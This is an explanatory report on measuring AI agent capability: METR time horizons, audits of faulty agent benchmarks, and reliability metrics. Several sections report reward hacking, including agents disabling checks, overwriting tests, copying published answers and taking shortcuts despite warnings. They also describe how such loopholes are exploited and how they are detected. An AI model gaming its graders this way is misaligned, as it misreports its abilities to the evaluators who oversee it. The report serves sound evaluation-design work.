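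The choice of human workers can affect how fast the time horizon appears to grow, as well as how long it is. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The SWE-bench times were estimates of how long an engineer would take after spending a few hours getting to know the code. METR suggested that these estimates might understate how long contractors would take, especially on the easier issues. That would make the early models' horizons look too short and the growth since then look too fast.

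METR's analysis treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few successful attempts or an estimate. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals around the horizons widened by 14%.

Failed attempts had a larger effect. If one person finishes a task in two hours and another gives up after six, two hours is probably too low an estimate of the usual time. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This partly counters METR's warning that its times are probably too long because the people it hires lack context.

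ErnestScribbler also calculated how the horizons would change if the human times were all too high or all too low by about as much as one person typically differs from another. The horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate.

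If METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, the measured times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need. The newest models' horizons would then be understated relative to those of older models, and the true growth would be faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

### Messier tasks

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, but real projects often have unclear goals, changing circumstances or mistakes that cannot be undone. To see whether this matters, METR rated its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length.

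Agents' performance on the messier half of the tasks followed a similar trend, with no sign of a plateau. This suggests that agents were improving at more than tidy puzzles. It is weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because even METR's messiest tasks came with instructions and were scored by a program. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real economic work, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

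In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that this gap is enormous, based on a comparison of METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

The comparison is indirect because its METR figures are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than measured by METR. The human times may also differ. If the companies counted the time of staff who knew the projects well, the gap between contractors' and maintainers' times could account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a roughly 2- to 7-fold difference with OpenAI.

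According to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated METR trend. This is more troubling for forecasters than a constant gap, which would delay the arrival of a given ability in real work by a fixed amount of time. If the slower growth continues, the METR trend will become less and less useful as a guide to what agents can do inside companies. But five months at one company is a short record, and employees may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

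### Other domains

In July 2025 METR applied its method to nine benchmarks of scientific reasoning, math, robotics, computer use and self-driving. METR describes the rates of improvement as generally similar to the original doubling time of seven months. The horizons varied widely, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so an agent could have a horizon of days in one kind of work and minutes in another.

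AI time horizons differ between domains, so a forecaster interested in accounting or robotics cannot assume that the software figure applies. However, the similar growth rates suggest that a domain with a short horizon may follow the leading ones with a delay.

The method works badly in some domains. A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little connection between human time and AI difficulty in tests of video understanding. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time only weakly predicts AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The connection is strong overall for METR's software tasks. In the 2025 study, task length explained about 83% of the variation in the average success rate.

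### Does each doubling mean the same?

METR's curve assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount every time the time humans need for it doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty was flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, which contradicts METR's assumption.

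To check whether their version made better predictions, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted results on the fifth. Their estimates were more accurate than those from an improved version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

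This mainly changes how to read the progress of 2023 and 2024, when a small gain in ability could raise a system's horizon from 4 minutes to 15. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But they warn that the relationship between a task's human time and its difficulty for AI could also become flat or steep for longer tasks, and that fitting only METR's curve would not reveal this. They propose plotting each task's estimated difficulty for AI against its human time whenever someone adds longer tasks, as METR did a month later.

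Nguyen and Fithian also used item-response theory, the statistical method behind many school exams, to estimate each AI system's ability on an abstract scale along with the difficulty of each task. When they rescaled the ability scores to match METR's chart, the scores were almost identical to the METR-style horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

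Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no existing measure can show how fast AI capability is growing. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall need a scale with equal units, like a thermometer's, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. Benchmark scores are related to capability, but equal gains in score may not reflect equal gains in capability.

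A small increase in a benchmark score could reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse. For work such as scientific breakthroughs, even occasional success would be transformative, and a higher success rate would add comparatively little. *General capability* accepts that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how many times better.

Human time has equal units, but equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in capability, as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows. This objection is strongest against arguments from the shape of the curve, such as the claim that the shorter doubling time shows progress has sped up. It is weaker against more concrete claims. For example, it is important that an agent completes many software tasks that take skilled people a full day, even if the last doubling was a smaller step than the one before.

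### Are there tasks that take a year?

Even with unlimited money, METR might have trouble finding suitable tasks much longer than a few weeks. Cotra points out that people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each action depends on everything before it. A simple browser game that takes a day to write has separate parts, but they constantly affect each other. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and several teammates can nearly always share a project that contains years of work. Many very long projects may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

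If so, an agent that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks might be able to take on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole in ways that a list of subtasks can't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Still, agents can keep far more detailed records than human teams do, because they are cheap to run and patient.

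Some results suggest that the horizon depends on how precisely a task is specified. By March 2026, agents had written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra estimated that agents had a horizon of more than 100 hours on such extremely well-specified tasks, when METR's best estimate on its own suite was about 12 hours.

One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team of people would need. A project that a hundred people could finish in a week by working in parallel would then count as a week long, even though it takes about two years of labor.

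## Audits of agent benchmarks and the design rules drawn from them

Benchmark results, including time horizons, can mislead if the tasks or the scoring are faulty. Since 2025, researchers have checked many popular agent benchmarks by rereading the tasks, rerunning the scoring programs and trying to pass the tasks without doing the work. Some of the faults made agents look far better than they were, and others made them look worse.

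### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a sound benchmark:

- Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability that the benchmark is meant to test.
- Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent did the task.

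Suppose an agent has to find a price on a website. If the website has closed, even a perfect agent fails. If the price is also in a file that it can open, the agent can succeed without searching. Both are faults of task validity. A scorer that accepts any answer containing the right number has a fault of outcome validity, because an agent could pass by listing every price from $1 to $100.

A benchmark can meet both conditions and still lack construct validity, for example if readers treat scores on simple puzzles as evidence about office work.

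### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They started with 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won awards at academic conferences. They also drew on published reports of faults, good practice in software testing and their own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist has three parts:

- The task validity part has ten checks. Designers should, for example, fix the versions of all software, clear leftover data between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and write a program that solves the task automatically.
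- The outcome validity part depends on the scoring method. A scorer that searches a reply for the right answer has to cope with the word "not" and with agents that list every possible answer. For program tests, designers should measure how much of the code the tests cover.
- The reporting part asks designers to publish their data and code, disclose known flaws, estimate how much those flaws affect scores, and include measures of statistical significance.

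Zhu and colleagues then applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Eight were published with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design. The researchers also ran experiments to measure how much particular flaws mattered, and used the checklist to improve an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench.

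| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service) | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that returns nothing scores 38% on airline tasks |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% with no task solved |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the input numbers but not their arrangement | Success rates about 31 points too high |
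| OSWorld (desktop computers) | Changes to websites broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | One agent's score on this section 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The scorer looks for a command without checking that it ran | Success rates about 33 points too high |

In τ-bench, some customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the scorer checks that the booking database is unchanged. An agent that never reads the request also passes this check. Such an agent scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. This flaw matters most for weak agents, since an agent that understands the rules and refuses has done the task correctly.

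SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent without the password could still see the names of the files inside and replace the files with a test that always passes. Zhu and colleagues showed that this was possible, but not that any published score came from it.

CVE-Bench includes an attack in which the agent makes a database pause and infers secrets from the length of the pause. The scorer searched the database log for the pause command, so agents could pass by putting the command anywhere in a request. A second fault let agents contact a server that should have been reachable only through a successful attack. Blocking that route lowered success rates by 10 percentage points.

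A flaw can also have little effect on scores. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's scoring errors inflated results by only 1.4% to 5.2%. Flaws are common, as the count of seven in ten shows, but we can't conclude from that count that most scores are badly wrong.

### Reward hacking

An agent engages in reward hacking when it earns a high score by a route that does not accomplish the intended task. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the transcripts of its own evaluations for this behavior. It found two kinds:

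- In solution contamination, the agent gets information that it would not have in the real situation. GPT-5 solved three hacking challenges on Cybench by finding the answers in online write-ups.
- In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scorer without doing the task. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, and it simply disabled the check. CAISI found five such successes by o4-mini in 498 tasks.

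Successful cheating appeared fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but failed attempts were much more common. Several models tried to edit the tests on SWE-bench Verified, for example, but the scorer restores the original tests before it runs them. CAISI warned that its search could have missed some cases.

A loophole distorts a score only if an agent uses it and gets credit for the result. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, built an audit around this point. They say that a benchmark has protocol validity if its tools, information and scoring keep the intended capability necessary for success. For each suspicious run, their audit asks whether the benchmark exposed a shortcut, whether the agent exploited it, and whether the resulting score is misleading. Where possible, they also calculate the "Mislead gap":

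G = S_exploit − S_intended

The first term is the score with the shortcut and the second is the score on the same task without it. An agent that scores 1.0 with the shortcut and would score 0.4 without it has a gap of 0.6.

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. They found exposed shortcuts and reward hacking in 67.0% of runs on Frontier Science and in 66.7% of tasks on AutoLab. Where they had a score for comparison, the scores differed by 0.45 to 1.00. The difference may be much smaller in ordinary runs, because many have no comparison score and many involve no shortcut.

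In some of the audited cases, whether a score is misleading depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. In one AutoLab task, agents must write an efficient procedure for sorting numbers. One agent submitted a published design already known to be optimal and got full marks. A human engineer could reasonably do the same. The score is misleading only if readers take it as evidence that the agent can discover such designs itself.

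*BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take a shortcut that they could ignore. In one of its three tasks, an agent must predict a number for each row of a table. Each row comes from a user or device with its own fixed offset. The same users or devices appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up their past values instead of learning the general pattern. This shortcut fails on a hidden test with new users or devices.

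Seven agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, took the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs. Half of the runs included an explicit warning against such methods, which lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. In at least 88% of the hacked runs for each of six agents, a language model judge found signs that the agent had recognized the problem.

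The 54.0% rate in the runs with the warning is more informative than the rate in the other runs, where the instructions stressed the public score and cheating could be seen as following them. Neither rate measures how often agents cheat on ordinary benchmarks, because Prasad and colleagues put a shortcut in every task. Together with CAISI's results, the two rates suggest that how often agents cheat depends heavily on how easy the shortcut is to find.

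Cheating has made METR's time horizon, an important forecasting measure, hard to interpret. METR (2026) normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40). Counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. According to R&D World, excluding them gave 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400), and METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is sensible because METR wants to know what a model can do honestly. But it could underestimate a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly, and nobody can identify those tasks from the cheating runs alone.

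Researchers have begun to automate the search for scoring flaws. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an agent that looks for flaws in a benchmark and tests each one to confirm it. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), models told to look for shortcuts could pass 22% of 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them. That figure measures how many tasks were vulnerable, not how often agents cheat under ordinary instructions.

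### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination can also happen before a run starts. If a model's training data included a benchmark's tasks and solutions, the model may reproduce a memorized solution instead of solving the task. This is a particular risk for SWE-bench because its bugs and fixes come from popular public projects.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from the original benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the tests rejected some correct solutions and that models had been trained on the answers.

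For the first, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One bug report asked a diagram tool to display Python type hints. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the report never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed.
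- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't describe. One task came from a code change that fixed three problems in a mathematics library. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model found hard, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. An honest agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room to measure further progress.

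As evidence for the second reason, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models over up to 15 turns to see what they remembered of the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled one task's text and fix from little more than its ID number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description did not, and correctly named the software release that introduced it.

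These examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not estimate how much this raised their scores. If all 31 of those GPT-5.2 successes came from memory, they would account for 6 points of its score. Remembering the original fix is especially useful on tasks with overly strict tests, because the fix contains details that the task description leaves out.

The tests could also be too lenient. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found tests accepting wrong fixes in 26 of the 500 tasks. That is only 5%, but Zhu and colleagues report that such errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect. A few bad tasks can reorder agents whose scores are nearly equal.

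OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. A pipeline of AI agents, with a human making the final decision, marked 200 tasks as broken, while software engineers marked 249. In one broken task, the description asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. An independent audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

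The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of the final score must come from broken ones. Some of these tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. On others, a model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The rise is too large for such faults to explain all of it, but the final score is weak evidence of how much sound work the models can do.

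### Faults in newer benchmarks

Careful checks before release do not prevent all of these problems. The makers of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, used human reviewers, language models and deliberate attempts to cheat. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited the benchmark and repaired 28 tasks. Some had more than one fault:

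- In 57% of the 28, the instruction and the tests disagreed. One task asked agents to speed up a database query, and its test also required the database file to remain identical, byte for byte, without telling them.
- In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed since release, such as a software package or a website.
- In 29%, the task allowed too little memory, disk space or time.

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on the old and new versions. Scores changed by up to 12 points, but the order of the agents stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean no change). No agent moved more than three places. A flawed benchmark can therefore still show roughly which agents are better. But forecasters also want to know how close agents are to completing all of the tasks, and the scores that measure this changed a lot.

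The repairs helped some agents, but the two weakest scored slightly lower on the new version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard. Faults in hard tasks can thus hide progress by the strongest agents, which is the progress forecasters most want to see.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models labeled every run, and people reviewed all the runs on which the models disagreed and some on which they agreed. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had done the task, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. One OSWorld task required the computer's battery level, but the virtual computer had no battery. On AssistantBench, whose tasks use the live web, agents ran into search engines that no longer worked and tests meant to keep bots out.

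If 10.7% of all failures were really successes, an agent with a reported success rate of 60% would have completed about 64% of its tasks. The true figure could be lower, because Dong and colleagues checked only failures, and some reported successes may also be wrong. The error rate was 17.5% on OSWorld and 21.7% on WebArena, but they found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks records in business software.

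Zhang and colleagues tested the scorers themselves by giving them solutions known to be right or wrong. They found more scorers that were too lenient than too strict:

- τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, still gave full marks for doing nothing on 23 airline tasks. On 33 other tasks, the scorer rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted about half of the solutions with a missing step or a slightly wrong value.
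- On Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 scorers accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. One gave full marks to a medical survival analysis in which random numbers had replaced the survival times.
- On DeepSWE, whose authors wrote the tests by hand, 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one block of changes removed.
- MCP-Atlas uses a language model as its scorer. It changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when it saw the same answer twice.

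These tests show which mistakes a scorer would miss but not how often agents make them, so the effect on published scores may be small.

### Building one task

To see where such faults enter and how designers can catch them, suppose a team wants to test whether agents can repair a bookkeeping program. The program lists a payment twice when a user uploads two bank statements that both include it. Every payment has a reference number from the bank, so a correct program keeps one copy of each.

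The team starts by writing the instruction as a bug report. The most likely fault is a requirement that appears only in the tests, such as a particular name for a new function. Two people who haven't seen the solution attempt the task from the instruction alone to catch this. If they fix the program and the tests still fail, either the instruction or the tests need to change. Their attempts also provide a human baseline.

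The instruction should also state all the rules that evaluators will enforce and no others, as CAISI advises. One of CAISI's prompts had banned looking up "any additional information" about a security flaw, even though human researchers would normally download the software's source code. CAISI changed the rule to allow such downloads.

Next, the team puts the program in a container. The project's version history may contain the real fix, so the team deletes everything after the bug report. It keeps the tests and the reference solution outside the container until the agent has stopped, then scores the work in a clean copy. Blocking internet access prevents the agent from finding the fix online, and keeping every software package at a set version prevents later updates from breaking the task. The container also needs spare capacity, and Buchanan and colleagues allowed at least 1.5 times the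 resources that the reference solution and its tests used.

The team then runs the reference solution through the scorer several times. If the solution fails, the environment or the scorer is broken, and if the result changes between runs, the scorer is unstable. Repeating this check after release catches many faults that appear later. The check can't show that the instruction is clear, because the person who wrote the reference solution already knew what the tests required.

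The scorer uploads two statements, one with 40 payments and one with 30, of which ten are on both. The program should end up with 60 payments. To test the scorer, the team writes several right and wrong fixes:

| Trial fix | Payments stored | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution, which skips known reference numbers | 60 | Pass |
| A different method, which deletes duplicates after each upload | 60 | Pass |
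| No change (the do-nothing agent) | 70 | Fail |
| Uploads switched off | 0 | Fail |
| Any overlapping statement rejected | 40 | Fail |
| One payment kept for each date and amount | 59 | Fail |

The last fix loses a payment because the customer bought two coffees at the same price on the same day. A scorer that only checks for repeated reference numbers would correctly fail the do-nothing agent, but it would pass the other three wrong fixes. A scorer that compares the agent's code with the reference solution would reject the second fix, which is correct. A scorer that compares the full list of stored payments with the correct list would judge all six correctly.

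The team then has several agents attempt the task and reads the transcripts of both successes and failures. If an agent wrote special code for the sample statement in the bug report, the team should score it on a statement with different payments. Another agent might have fixed the bug but failed because it changed a date format the instruction never mentioned. If every agent fails an easy task, or weak agents solve a hard one, the team should look for a fault before drawing conclusions about the agents' ability.

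Publishing the task can put the bug report and the fix into training data, so the team keeps a set of similar tasks private. If a new model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, and older models did not, contamination is a likely reason.

### What the checks cost

Human review takes a lot of work and still misses faults. OpenAI's original screening of SWE-bench took about 5,100 reviews, and the later audit of 138 tasks took at least 828 more. Longer tasks take more work to check. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 tasks that take people a median of 1.6 hours, and two people completed each task as part of the checks. If the average time is close to the median, completing the tasks took them about 350 hours in total, not counting repairs.

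AI agents can do part of the work of auditing a benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues had agents examine each task, its past runs and users' complaints. The agents flagged 71% of the tasks that were eventually repaired, and 57% of the tasks they flagged were among those repaired. This makes agents useful for deciding which tasks people should check first, but less suited to making the final decision. Zhang and colleagues found the same limitation when they audited Agents' Last Exam. Their auditing agent reported 723 possible faults, and a second agent, trying to refute them, rejected all but 158.

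Evaluators must also choose between reading transcripts by hand and searching them with language models. CAISI had too many to read by hand, so it used language models. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, and to its knowledge no cheating has inflated those results. Manual review is worth the effort for tests that inform safety decisions. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in a study of AISI's hacking tests broke or tried to get around the rules.

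A team with little money should start by running the reference solution and a do-nothing agent. Both checks cost almost nothing once the task exists, and the second would have exposed the flaw that let a do-nothing agent score 38% on τ-bench. Near-miss solutions take more thought to write but catch faults these two checks miss.

### Strict scoring and realistic tasks

Many of these checks make a benchmark less like real work. CAISI now runs its coding tests without internet access, which prevents agents from copying published fixes. Human programmers routinely look things up, so an offline test may underestimate what an agent could do for an employer. As a compromise, CAISI lets agents install software and visit approved websites during hacking tests.

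*OSWorld 2.0* replaced live websites with 31 copies that its makers control. This prevents outside changes from breaking tasks, as they did in the original OSWorld, but agents also don't face the bot checks and redesigned pages they would meet on the real web.

Scoring by program also limits which tasks a benchmark can include. *OSWorld 2.0* uses language model judges only for decisions a program can't make, such as whether an email suits its context. These decisions make up 11.5% of the total score, and no task depends on them for more than half of its points. The designers tested each judge on correct answers and on similar wrong ones. They removed a task if they could neither list the acceptable results nor make the instruction more precise.

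Removing such tasks makes the scores more reliable but the benchmark less representative. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's reviewers discarded 68.3% of the SWE-bench tasks they screened, often because the description was vague or the tests too strict. Software engineers routinely get vague bug reports and have to ask questions or make a sensible guess. An agent's score on the remaining tasks is therefore better evidence of its ability to carry out clear instructions than of its ability to do an engineer's job. This is one reason Open Philanthropy's call accepted human grading.

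## Repeated runs: reliability, set-up and cost

Even with sound tasks and a sound scorer, one run per task doesn't show whether the agent would succeed reliably, or whether it might do much better with another scaffold or a larger budget. Evaluators can test reliability by running the same agent several times, and the effect of the scaffold or budget by changing only that and running the agent again.

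### pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in four runs (1 − 0.3^4), but only a 24% chance of four successes (0.7^4).

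Two agents with the same average success rate on a benchmark can have very different results on these measures:

| Agent | One attempt | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 70% chance on every task | 70% | 99% | 24% |
| Always solves 70% of tasks, never the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

METR's repeated runs showed that real agents fall somewhere in between. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and had about a 25% chance of succeeding eight times out of eight. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, the second figure would have been 2%. An 80% time horizon can't distinguish dependable agents from erratic ones, since both can succeed on 80% of tasks of a given length.

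Pass@k suits questions where one success is enough. A hacker can keep trying if each attempt takes little effort and nobody notices the failures. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking into a system would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent attempts. Pass@k also suits a programmer whose tests reliably identify the one good solution among several. It is a poor guide when nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. For example, four different tax returns, one of them correct, are of little use to a taxpayer who can't tell which one it is.

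Pass^k is better for judging whether an agent can do a job dependably, such as handling refunds without supervision. To have a 50% chance of handling 100 similar requests without a failure, an agent needs a success rate of 99.3% on each.

Evaluators should calculate both measures for each task and then average them, because applying the formulas to the average success rate ignores differences between tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs on one task. Of the 70 ways to choose four of those runs, 15 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Calculating 0.75^4 instead gives 32%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average. Every choice of four runs includes at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%.

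### The Princeton reliability study

Succeeding every time is only part of what people mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed a broader definition from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divided reliability into four dimensions and measured them with 12 metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | How the researchers measured it |
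|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions in a similar order, and similar costs | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it succeeds | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
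| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | A language model reads the transcript |

For each task, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

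The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA's 165 public questions and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, since the other 24 have known errors. They ran each benchmark with one scaffold. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. Agents may be less consistent at the settings people normally use.

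**Consistency.** Agents often failed tasks that they had solved in another run. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks. With five runs per task, a score of 0.87 means that 14% to 20% of tasks had mixed results, and a score of 0.55 means that 47% to 70% did. Agents usually chose similar kinds of actions in each run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

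These scores replace lower ones from February 2026, when *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30% to 75%. The original formula counted every task with mixed results as completely inconsistent, which could easily have made agents seem more erratic than they were.

**Robustness.** Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats. Rewording the instructions to include the typos and abbreviations real users make hurt performance more. On GAIA, agents kept between 66% and 100% of their normal accuracy, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for those tasks. The test of failing tools used a 20% fault rate, but in the published pseudocode the program retries a failed call up to three times, so the agent would see an error in only about 2% of calls.

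**Predictability.** Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but not consistently better at identifying which tasks they had failed. For most models on τ-bench, setting aside their lowest-confidence answers would have helped about as much as setting aside answers at random, so a company could not rely on such an agent to pick out the cases a person should check.

**Safety.** The newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. These results depend on GPT-4o's analysis of the transcripts, and that analysis may contain errors.

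### Did reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that accuracy had risen quickly over about two years while reliability had improved only a little. The dashboard's scores for successive models show the pattern:

| Older and newer model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% to 79.2% | 0.74 to 0.84 |
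| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% to 80.8% | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 |

The Gemini scores come from Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, and the others from its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Agent* pages.

It is fairer to compare gains in accuracy and reliability as shares of the distance to a perfect score, because reliability scores started higher and a gain of 0.10 in reliability is not equivalent to ten points of accuracy. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro closed 50% of the distance in accuracy and 18% in reliability. On τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash closed 53% in accuracy and 50% in reliability, and GPT-5.5 closed 48% and 42%. Reliability therefore clearly lagged accuracy on GAIA, but the lag was small for two of the three pairs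 on τ-bench, where 26 tasks are too few to measure it precisely.

Part of the lag also comes from how the metrics are defined. The researchers designed them so that better accuracy would not automatically raise them. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it four times out of five, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, even though its pass^5 rises from 0 to 33% and nearly any user would prefer the new agent. On GAIA, one agent with 25.7% accuracy had the same reliability score, 0.82, as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 76.2% accuracy. Many agents are also close to the maximum for robustness, so that third of the overall score has little room to improve.

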